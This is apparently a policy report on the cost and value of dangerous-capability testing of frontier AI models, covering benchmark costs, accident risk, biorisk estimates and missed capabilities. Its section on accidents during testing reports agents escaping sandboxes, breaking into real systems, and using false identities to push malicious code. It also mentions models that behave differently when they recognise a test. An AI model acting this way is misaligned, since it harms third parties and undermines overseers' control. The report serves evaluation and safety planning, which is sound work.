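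### Why exams shrink more than agent tests

Testers can run some exams with far less computing. HELM, a collection of language tests from Stanford University, covers 42 kinds of task. Researchers who reanalysed it found they could cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Another group shortened MMLU, a general knowledge exam, from 14,000 questions to 100 and could still estimate a model's score to within about 2%.

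Most exam questions add little information, because nearly all models get the easy ones right and the hardest ones wrong, and many of the rest overlap. Researchers can therefore use earlier models' answers to find the few questions that separate strong models from weak ones, then estimate the full score from those. Each question costs about the same small amount, so dropping 99% of them saves about 99% of the money.

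An agent test starts with far fewer tasks, often only a few dozen or a few hundred. Each task is a long series of actions, and the result varies between attempts, so a tester who drops too many tasks is left with a few noisy results. The best method Hugging Face found keeps only tasks that earlier agents passed between 30% and 70% of the time, which cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Tests in which the agent has to train a new model hardly shrink, because they measure the training itself.

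Dangerous-capability evaluations may not achieve even these savings. The researchers wanted to keep models in the right order, whereas a safety tester needs to know whether one model has crossed a threshold. Dropping the tasks that earlier agents almost always failed does little harm to a ranking, but those tasks are the most likely to reveal a new ability. The filter would have removed Zero Energy, for example, because GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

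AISI's free tool optstop can also cut costs by continuing a test where the results are still uncertain and stopping it where the estimates are precise or stable enough. Hugging Face points out that a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same test on the same model, because each publishes only a final score. If they shared detailed records, the next group could spend its money on something new. Records of biology or hacking tests would have to stay within a trusted group, though, because publishing them could be dangerous.

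### Comparing models with people

A score often means little without knowing how people do on the same tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. To estimate it, METR used 170 tasks and paid people with relevant experience to attempt many of them.

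David Rein, a METR researcher who worked on the paper, estimated in a 2025 podcast interview (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*) that the human attempts at the main set of tasks had cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. Creating the tasks cost even more.

Human comparison gets much more expensive as models improve, because the tasks have to get longer. Suppose that three experts attempt each task at $100 an hour. Thirty tasks of eight hours each would cost $72,000. Thirty tasks that each take a working month, or 167 hours, would cost about $1.5 million, and the testers would also need to find people willing to spend a month on one. (These are illustrative figures, but the lower one fits Rein's range.)

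METR has already started to cut costs. Its expanded set of 228 tasks includes 31 that take eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of these (METR, 2026). Cheaper estimates of task length lower K, but they also make a model's score harder to interpret.

### Why the bill rises at the frontier

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reports that from April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. But the cost of running whichever model was best at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year over the same period.

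Both can be true because the best models reach their scores by using more computing. If the price of computing fell tenfold but a slightly better score took a hundred times as much of it, that score would cost ten times as much. Only five to seven models had held the record on each test, so the 3-to-18 range is rough. Safety testers care mostly about the newest and most capable models, so they face the rising price.

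In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier estimates that thorough and timely evaluation will cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. This order-of-magnitude estimate is plausible, since running the leaderboard's full set of agent tests with eight repeats every quarter would cost about $1.3 million a year, excluding the cost of building new tests.

Cottier gives another reason to pay for expensive tests early. By his figures, once a model has shown a new ability, the cost of using that ability falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. An expensive test of today's best model therefore shows what many more people will soon be able to afford. Zero Energy gave a small example of this fall in cost, with the newer of the two successful models breaking into the network for 39% of what the older one had needed.

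Testers also have to replace tests that have become too easy for the best models. METR doubled its number of long tasks in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* described even the expanded set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models failed few of the tasks. Similarly, a model beat Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. AISI can still use the range to tell when other companies' models reach the same level, and it expects to test some of them, so the money it spent on the range isn't wasted. But it can no longer use the range to tell which of two stronger models is more dangerous.

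A replacement test usually costs more than the original. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, gives the example of EquiStamp, which tests models for others. A client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's chief executive, said that to do this responsibly his team would have to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. He would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. For a test with 20 flaws, this information would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

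Such a test would also soon become useless, because a flaw is useful only while it stays unpublished. Keeping it secret, however, leaves everyone who uses the software exposed. One AI company told Canal not to worry, because its model could search the open internet for new flaws. That would save the purchase price but risk a serious accident.

### Time before release

A test that holds up a release keeps the public from using the model in the meantime and may cost the developer sales. This delay belongs in K. If the developer delays the release because of a positive result, that delay is part of the response cost, C, and including it in K as well would count it twice.

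Delay can easily cost more than everything else. If each week cost a hypothetical $20 million, waiting eight weeks for a biology trial would cost $160 million. At the break-even prior, the illustrative test is worthwhile only if K is no more than about $34.8 million. The test itself costs $2 million, which leaves enough for a delay of about eleven days. If the response cost $500 million instead of $50 million, a wait of up to about 16 weeks could be worthwhile at that case's break-even prior.

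Developers usually allow much less time than that. Righetti puts the gap between the end of training and the planned release at days or a few weeks, and developers launched four new frontier models during his trial. Some testers told Axios that they now get days where they used to get weeks. They often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage. A larger grant buys them no more testing, because the developer controls the access. Developers also control AISI's access, since it has no legal power to make companies share their models.

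Agent tests can sometimes fit into the gap before launch. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI launched it. Righetti proposes running trials on a separate schedule, perhaps one every six months, with quicker tests on each model in between. A developer could then release a model on the quick results and tighten its safeguards if the next trial went badly. He accepts that this works only if the developer can reverse the release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. It doesn't work for models with published weights, so K must include the full cost of waiting for those models.

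### Accidents during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems on their own during safety testing, Axios reported. OpenAI said that Astra, then an upcoming model, was not involved and that the company was testing its safeguards and security controls on a larger scale. Anthropic also disclosed accidents, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* describes cases at both companies in which agents escaped their sandboxes (sealed-off environments) and did harmful things online to complete their tasks.

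AISI also had an accident that month. Its *Incident Report* covers an exercise in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges over 122 runs. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents against real people and organisations, across ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to get malicious code approved for a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

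AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access this time, so they did not break out of a sandbox. It had done this, and switched off the developers' cyber filters, to measure what a capable attacker might do. It had also set up some tasks wrongly, which led the agents to believe they couldn't succeed within the rules. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier, weaker models, and acknowledged that it had not revisited that judgment quickly enough.

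On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within an hour. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which AISI published on 1 October, describes three changes: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how AISI designs tests and their environments. Several AISI teams worked on these changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and AISI could then resume most of its testing.

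The pause itself was expensive. As an illustration, if 20 people had worked on the changes for two months at $200,000 a year each, their time would have cost about $670,000. AISI also couldn't run its highest-risk cyber tests on new models during those two months, a loss that is hard to put a dollar value on.

To include future accidents in K, a funder can multiply the number of runs the test needs by the share of runs in which an agent does something unauthorised, the chance that such a run causes damage, and the average damage when it does. The first two numbers can come from the AISI exercise, in which agents did something unauthorised in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%. If 1% of unauthorised runs caused damage, averaging $5 million, the expected cost would be $500,000, the figure in the table at the start of this section. That is about $4,100 a run, or 24 times the median computing cost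 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy.

The 1% chance of damage is a guess, and AISI's harmless outcome does little to support it. If the true chance were 20%, ten independent runs would all end harmlessly about 11% of the time. At 20%, the expected cost of accidents rises to $10 million and K to $11.5 million. The illustrative test would then be worth running only for priors between about 0.26% and 2.0%, compared with 0.11% and 2.6% before.

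The 8% is also an average over models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had nine of the ten bad runs, in 43 attempts, a rate of 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 35, and the other five models had none in 44 combined. The runs weren't independent either, since one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. A funder should therefore start from the rate for the most capable recent model and allow for several bad runs at once. The rate may also rise with new models. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra tried to plant malicious code in simulated software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

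K should include only the risk that testing adds. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests, long before any public release. If the developer's own staff would be using the model anyway, some of that danger exists even without the evaluation. But testers switch off the filters and open the internet connection specifically for the evaluation, so all the risk from those choices belongs in K.

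The same arithmetic shows how much to spend on prevention. If live monitoring costs $200,000 and halves an expected accident cost of $500,000, it saves $250,000, slightly more than its price. If the expected accident cost is $10 million, the same monitoring saves $5 million, and much more expensive precautions become worthwhile too. Cutting off internet access entirely would remove most of the risk at almost no expense, but it would take away tools that a real attacker has, so the test might miss a dangerous model.

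## Estimating the probability and size of a harm that has not happened

A funder can estimate most of the test cost from salaries, computing bills and past accidents. Nobody has comparable records for p, the probability that a model has the dangerous capability, or for L, the expected harm if the developer releases such a model without a response.

L contains a second probability, that of the misuse or misalignment that turns a capability into harm. To judge whether AI increases biological risk, as Reuel, Casper and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, argue, researchers need a sound theory of how a model could lead to harm as well as a robust way to test that theory. For one kind of catastrophe, L works out as:

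L = (annual probability with the model − annual probability without it) × average damage × years the model is available

Suppose p is 1% and a model with the capability would raise the annual probability of an epidemic by one percentage point. Releasing the untested model then raises that probability by 1% of one percentage point, or one in 10,000. L already accounts for the rarity of attacks, so someone who also lowers p to one in 10,000 because attacks are rare would underestimate the expected harm by a factor of 100. Treating a 1% chance of the capability as a 1% chance of an epidemic would overestimate it by a factor of 100.

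If the public can already use a similar model, a new one may add very little harm, and the subtraction in the formula accounts for this. The number of years depends on the type of release and is highest for a model with published weights.

### Whether a model has the capability

The usual way to estimate p for a future model is to extend the trend in test scores, but the result depends on the scale. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in six months, a straight line puts it at 10% a year and a half later, while continued doubling puts it at 32%. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) lists among his own mistakes not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Doubling can't continue all the way to 100%, so a sensible curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

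A trend in exam scores also gives little information about p until somebody decides which score corresponds to the danger. It helps to test for precursors, which are easier abilities that a model would need before it could have the dangerous one. For example, a model that can't break into a weakly defended network is very unlikely to break into a hardened one. Suppose a new model has a 30% chance of passing the easier test, and one in ten models that pass it has the dangerous capability. Then p is 3% before the easier test, 10% after a pass and close to zero after a failure.

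The one-in-ten figure is difficult to estimate because it has to come from earlier models tested on both tasks, and there may be only a handful. A precursor may also give little warning. With AISI's small network, the warning came only about eight months before models broke into Zero Energy.

### How past forecasts have fared

Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months, including some of his own, with what had happened by October 2026. He had expected faster progress than most people.

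| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time, as measured by METR | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
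| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

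Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, reported that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had also surprised most experts. But forecasters don't always err in the same direction. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the history of AI forecasts partly in response to the view that the field was prone to repeated hype. Some recent forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill and the benchmark closest to a dangerous capability.

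One way to correct p for underestimation is to shift the forecast's dates. Suppose a forecaster gives a capability a 0.5% chance of appearing within one year and a 3% chance within two. If progress has been twice as fast as the forecaster expected, 3% is the better estimate for next year's model. In the illustrative example, this correction raises p from inside the testing range to above it, so the developer should respond without waiting for a test.

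A funder shouldn't apply such a correction forever, because doubling the speed of a forecast that already allows for fast progress would overshoot. Todd had wrongly expected progress to slow towards its earlier rate. By the end of 2025 he had corrected for that and for the mistake about scale, and his forecasts improved.

There is also less reason to apply the correction to L than to p. Todd and most other forecasters underestimated what models could do, but they correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. How quickly the economy changes is only loosely related to how quickly criminals would change, but this record does suggest that a funder who raises p for past underestimation should not automatically raise L as well.

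### Historical rates of attacks and accidents

Estimates of the second probability can start from the history of terrorism. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) used that history to estimate the risk that one person or a very small group sets off an epidemic with an engineered virus.

One database lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents from 1993 to 2024. Righetti judged that about two people with science degrees in the historical record might have pursued an epidemic virus if they could have, which he converted to about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates. He got a rate about ten times higher from attempts to assassinate US presidents. He thought epidemic terrorism was probably rarer than that, but he also suspected that many plots go unrecorded. He settled on a rate of 0.03, with a 90% range from 0.003 to 0.3.

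The public record shows about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Government agencies may have better data, but they keep it private. Terrorism also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, so an average over 30 years can be badly wrong for any particular year.

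The estimated rate of accidental pandemics depends on whether one disputed event is counted. Many researchers believe that the 1977 flu pandemic came from a failed vaccine trial or a laboratory accident. If it did, people have caused one pandemic in about 50 years, a rate of 2% a year; otherwise, the count is zero. Even a count of zero would be weak evidence that the risk is low, because with a true risk of 1.5% a year there would still be a 47% chance of no such pandemic in 50 years.

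The historical rates come from before AI could help, so Righetti put them into a model of the steps to an epidemic. The model multiplies the number of people who could make a known virus and avoid being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release starts an epidemic, and the average number of deaths. He then assumed that AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, that it could also help them plan an attack, and that more of them would try.

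| | Without AI help (90% range) | With AI help (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Annual probability of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.8%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (about 1,000 to 305,000) |

At $8.75 million a death, a value based on US government guidance, the extra 12,000 deaths come to about $100 billion a year. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their median probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Because they had all read Righetti's draft first, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

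Multiplying the chances of success at each step of an attack can give too low a total, because anyone who completes the first step is probably more skilled and determined than average. An analyst who gives each of five steps a 50% chance gets a total of about 3%, but if the chance at each step is really 80% for people who have got that far, the total is 33%. Righetti warned his reviewers about this, but one replied that success in the laboratory and success in avoiding detection were too closely linked to separate.

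The steps can also affect each other. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if science graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if the share who try rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. An evaluation can measure the change in success but not the change in how many people try. AI could easily cause both, since people are more likely to attempt something they expect to work.

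### Asking experts

The Forecasting Research Institute skipped most of the separate steps and asked people for the final probability. Its *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the 2025 study, which surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters. Some experts worked at leading molecular biology laboratories and others were researchers at think tanks. Of the experts, 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

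Each person estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The researchers then described 13 abilities that AI might have and asked for a new estimate assuming each one. If AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

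Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in April 2025. For this ability, p was close to 100% when most of the panel would have estimated it to be low.

Experts in the study also estimated the risk with safeguards in place. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median estimate of the annual risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if the most advanced models' weights were also kept private, the models were protected against jailbreaks, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. On these medians, the safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or 89%. This is close to the 80% that the illustrative response prevents, but a developer can't make DNA suppliers screen orders, so its own response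 would be less effective.

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may overstate the effect of the ability itself. If AI matches top virologists by early 2026, it has probably improved at many other things too, and the experts may have allowed for those improvements in their estimates. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* later asked 77 forecasters for the risk in 2028, as part of work on the biology trial with 153 novices. By then o3 had already met the condition for the 1.5% estimate, yet the median was again 0.3%. The later survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should if anything have raised the estimate. The two panels consisted of different people, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, a funder should treat 1.5% as a high estimate of the effect of passing the virology exam.

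In the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. The result can also depend on who is on the panel. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament generally predicted lower catastrophic and extinction risks than biological risk experts did. Superforecasters have predicted AI progress badly and geopolitics well, so it would make sense to ask AI experts about p and to give superforecasters more weight on whether people would carry out attacks.

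Forecasts are getting cheaper. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and that AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that professional forecasters scored higher than a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but the difference was not statistically significant. A funder can therefore update estimates for every new model at little expense. But L depends on what would happen if a capable model were available, and Alexander lists conditional forecasts like this first among the things AI forecasters have not yet proved they can do.

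### From forecasts to an expected loss

The 2025 medians imply that AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk. This estimate is rough because it subtracts one median from another, and the person who gave the median answer to one question may not have given it to the other. An epidemic in the study kills at least 100,000 people, so the expected extra toll is at least 1,200 deaths a year, or $10.5 billion at $8.75 million a death. That is close to the illustrative loss of $10 billion, but the forecast covers AI in general, and one model would account for only part of the added risk.

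The minimum toll understates the average. Righetti instead used 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, based on natural pandemics. This figure raises the expected loss to about $263 billion a year.

The next table adds the forecasters' disagreement. The later survey gives the spread of estimates only for the overall risk, so the table assumes that AI multiplies every forecaster's estimate by five, as it did for the median expert in 2025.

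| Overall risk without the new ability | Added by AI, in percentage points | Annual loss at 100,000 deaths | Annual loss at 2.5 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (lower quartile) | 0.02 | $175 million | $4.4 billion |
| 0.3% (median) | 1.2 | $10.5 billion | $263 billion |
| 1% (upper quartile) | 4 | $35 billion | $875 billion |

The largest figure is 5,000 times the smallest, and half of the forecasters gave answers at or outside the two quartiles. The choice of dollar value assigned to a death widens the range further. Righetti lists other defensible values from $1.3 million to $3 million, some of which allow for lower incomes outside rich countries. Using the lowest would cut every loss in the table by 85%.

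With the other illustrative numbers unchanged, a developer with a prior of 1% should release the model untested if L is $175 million, test it if L is $10.5 billion, and respond immediately if L is $875 billion.

### Asteroids: a rare harm with a measurable rate

Governments also pay to search for asteroids that might hit the Earth, though no impact in modern times has killed large numbers of people. The decision resembles the one about AI evaluations, but astronomers have much better data, including craters from old impacts. NASA's *A Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search* shows a crater made around 50,000 years ago by an iron asteroid about 60 metres wide, which hit with the energy of more than 10 megatons of TNT. Astronomers can also use telescopes to count the asteroids that orbit near the Earth, and can calculate where each one is going.

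Researchers can estimate the risk of an event that nobody has witnessed. Righetti gives the chance of a 2-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth in any year as one in a million. Assuming such an impact would kill a billion people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year.

NASA's advisers could also set a target as a share of total risk. *Update to determine the feasibility of enhancing the search and characterization* (Stokes, 2017) recommends a search system that would eliminate 90% of the risk from asteroids under a kilometre wide that might otherwise arrive without warning. Nobody could set an equivalent target for AI evaluations, because nobody knows the total risk.

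Asteroid and AI risks would still differ in two other ways even if AI forecasts improved. Attackers choose methods that defenders have overlooked, whereas an asteroid's course doesn't depend on whether anyone is looking for it. Once astronomers know an asteroid's orbit, they can usually predict its path for decades, but a test result applies to one model and goes out of date when somebody gives that model better tools.

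Good estimates of a risk don't guarantee funding, either. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. SpaceNews reported that Congress then provided no new money for the survey, and that the National Research Council considered the $4 million the country was spending each year too little.

### The objection that the numbers are invented

Many people would reject this kind of estimate altogether. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says that the evidence behind the most serious warnings is limited, and that informed people still disagree because no AI-enabled attack on the scale of those warnings has happened. Critics can fairly say that a formula makes guesses look like measurements. If defensible inputs can justify releasing, testing or responding, an analyst can choose the answer first and then find inputs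 that support it.

Extreme losses make this worse. At $8.75 million a death, the deaths of all 8 billion people would be a loss of $70,000 trillion. If releasing a capable model carries a one-in-a-million chance of this, on top of the illustrative $10 billion loss, L rises to $80 billion and the break-even prior falls from 0.625% to 0.078%. If the chance is one in 10,000, L is about $7 trillion, and the developer should respond to any model with more than a one-in-100,000 chance of having the capability. Nobody can tell from evidence whether the chance is one in a million or one in 10,000, yet that guess affects the result more than anything else in the calculation.

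The price per life doesn't make sense at this scale, because it is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. A loss of $70,000 trillion is about 700 times what the world produces in a year. Even an enormous loss L doesn't justify a bigger testing budget, because it is a reason to respond without testing.

An analyst can give a range for each number and check whether the best choice changes within it. If it doesn't, a more precise figure isn't needed, as with the funder who could only place the prior between 0.2% and 2%. But if the range for L is as wide as the one in the table, this method can't settle the decision, because any of the three choices could be best. People also give ranges that are much too narrow. Carlini (2025) asked people for 90% ranges on future AI progress, and on a question about programming contests the ranges were so narrow and scattered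 that at most half could contain the true answer.

A funder who wants the lowest expected cost needs the mean of a wide range rather than the median, because a few very bad possibilities can pull the mean far higher. Righetti's figure of 14,000 deaths is close to the middle of a range that runs from about 1,000 to 305,000. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, a common choice for quantities that vary by large multiples, the mean is about 58,000.

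**Break-even figures.** A funder can ask whether p and L are above the level at which the decision changes, instead of estimating them exactly. At a prior of 1%, the illustrative response is cheaper than an untested release if L is more than $6.25 billion, or about 700 expected deaths. A panel can probably judge whether the figure is above or below 700 with more confidence than it can name one. But the forecasters in the table would still disagree, since their estimates amount to between 20 and 100,000 deaths a year. If the funder fixes L and asks about p instead, the uncertainty remains, because the break-even prior ranges from 0.007% to 36% across the same table.

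An analyst can exclude outcomes above some size so that they don't dominate the average. In one of Righetti's examples, a lognormal curve gives an epidemic an average of 2.7 million deaths. Excluding outcomes above 10 million deaths lowers the average to 1.7 million, although only about 5% of outcomes are that large. Averages based on real pandemic records are just as sensitive to a cutoff. Most of the estimates Righetti compared put the average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but excluding events that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

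Capping the size of the harm keeps the speculative part of the curve from determining the whole result, but the result then depends heavily on the cap chosen. A cap also excludes the disasters that many funders most want to prevent. It is more useful as a check on whether the decision depends on extreme cases. If the decision is the same with and without the cap, the argument about those cases doesn't matter.

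**Precaution.** A stricter rule is to respond to every model that might be dangerous until somebody shows that it's safe. This is one reading of the precautionary principle, a version of which appears in EU law. It doesn't require estimating L, and it suits irreversible harms. But almost any new model has some chance of being dangerous. If one model in 1,000 had the illustrative capability, responding to all 1,000 would cost $50 billion and prevent $8 billion of expected harm. Responses can also cause harm, for instance by blocking people who are developing vaccines. To avoid responding to every model, a regulator has to decide how likely the danger must be, which requires estimating p.

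**Fixed risk limits.** A regulator could instead forbid any release that raises the annual chance of a major epidemic by more than, say, one in 10,000. This avoids having to put a price on a death or decide how to treat the worst cases, but it still requires an estimate of the probability. With a prior of 1%, the median forecast in the table implies an added risk of 1.2 in 10,000, just over the limit. The lower quartile implies one in 500,000, well under the limit, and the upper quartile implies four in 10,000.

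A fixed limit would also require the same response whether that response cost $50 million or $5 billion, and it gives no reason to reduce a risk just under the limit, even if doing so would be cheap. If the limit applies to each model separately, 20 models that each just meet it could together add 0.2 percentage points of risk a year, two-thirds of the median expert's estimate of the total risk without the new abilities.

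## Missed dangers and how spending reduces them

Once a funder has rough figures for p and L, the value of a test depends heavily on its false negative rate, β, which is how often it misses a capability that is present. In the illustrative example, at the break-even prior of 0.625%, each percentage point of β costs about $500,000. Cutting β from 20% to 10% would therefore be worth about $5 million, more than twice the price of the test.

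### What a failed task shows

When a model fails a task, the tester learns only that it did not succeed under those conditions. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) defines a success rate as depending on the model, the testing procedure, the tasks, the information the model sees, its environment, the software that runs it and its computing budget. Changing any factor other than the model can still change the score.

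In one older cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory errors in software. With better scaffolding built by another team, the same model exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) use this case in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* to argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because a failure may only mean that the tester hasn't found the right method.

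A negative result is evidence that a model lacks the dangerous capability, and this evidence is stronger when β, the share of dangerous models the test misses, is lower. With a 1% prior and the illustrative error rates, including a β of 20%, a negative result lowers the probability of the capability to 0.22%. If β is 50% instead, it lowers the probability only to 0.56%.

Nobody knows β. To measure it directly, testers would need a set of models known to have the dangerous capability, so they could count how many passed as safe. The nearest substitute is to retest models that have already failed a task, using better tools or a bigger budget.

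### Where misses come from

Weak elicitation causes many misses, as it did with GPT-4 Turbo. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may also fail a test simply by refusing, so AISI tested the two Astra models with their cyber safeguards off.

Testers may also miss a capability because they make too few attempts. If a model succeeds on a share s of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − s)ⁿ. A model with a 26% success rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. For a model that succeeds only 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

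Any method that saves money by stopping early can miss rare successes. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the method behind AISI's optstop tool. By default, the tool stops repeating a task once the 97% range for the success rate is less than five percentage points wide. By a simple calculation, about 70 failures in a row would satisfy that rule. When measured success is below 1%, the tool therefore requires a range one-fifth as wide, which would take about 350 failures in a row. In its main trials, optstop saved between 57% and 97% of planned runs, but no model in those trials scored low enough to trigger this safeguard, which Pilditch tested separately.

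Short access before release makes both problems worse. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a tester with four days of access could complete only two such runs in a row. The tester could run several at once only if the developer's usage cap allowed it.

The developer may also keep improving the model after the test. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's network The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That difference could be chance, but the newer version also completed a second range, a simulated industrial control system, that no earlier model had completed.

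The remaining missed dangers come from testing the wrong things and from models that behave differently when they recognise a test. More computing power does little to fix either problem. It does help with tasks that a model could finish if it had longer to work, and AISI has measured how much it helps with those.

### AISI's study of computing budgets

In March 2026, AISI and the testing company Irregular reported the first results in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. They gave models much larger token budgets than usual, and AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded these tasks as failures.

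The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase averages about 5.4 percentage points per doubling and is enough to move a model past a capability threshold.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended the work to 12 models and seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. In the main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted each task ten times, with the same simple scaffold and a budget of 5 million to 30 million tokens. When the text of an attempt grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could also submit a new answer after a wrong one, and in half of the attempts the researchers told it whether each answer was correct. They also included earlier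 AISI results on 71 short hacking tasks and The Last Ones.

The average gains from exceeding the usual budget varied widely.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
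| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems. Scores on the two software benchmarks improved little, partly because testers already run them with large budgets. HealthBench's usual budget is small, but all six models still levelled off within it, and more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference.

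AISI suggests that computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an exploit. The spending curve for hacking therefore probably doesn't apply to advice on laboratory biology, where a wrong answer may go unnoticed until somebody does the experiment. HealthBench is the closest of the seven benchmarks to that situation, though it doesn't measure a dangerous capability.

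On HealthBench, extra attempts helped even though longer ones did not. When McFadyen and colleagues split the largest budget among ten attempts and counted the best one, the share of conversations above a fixed score rose from 50% to 78%. The same split added less than three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath. For long tasks, testers should therefore make each attempt long enough before adding more attempts.

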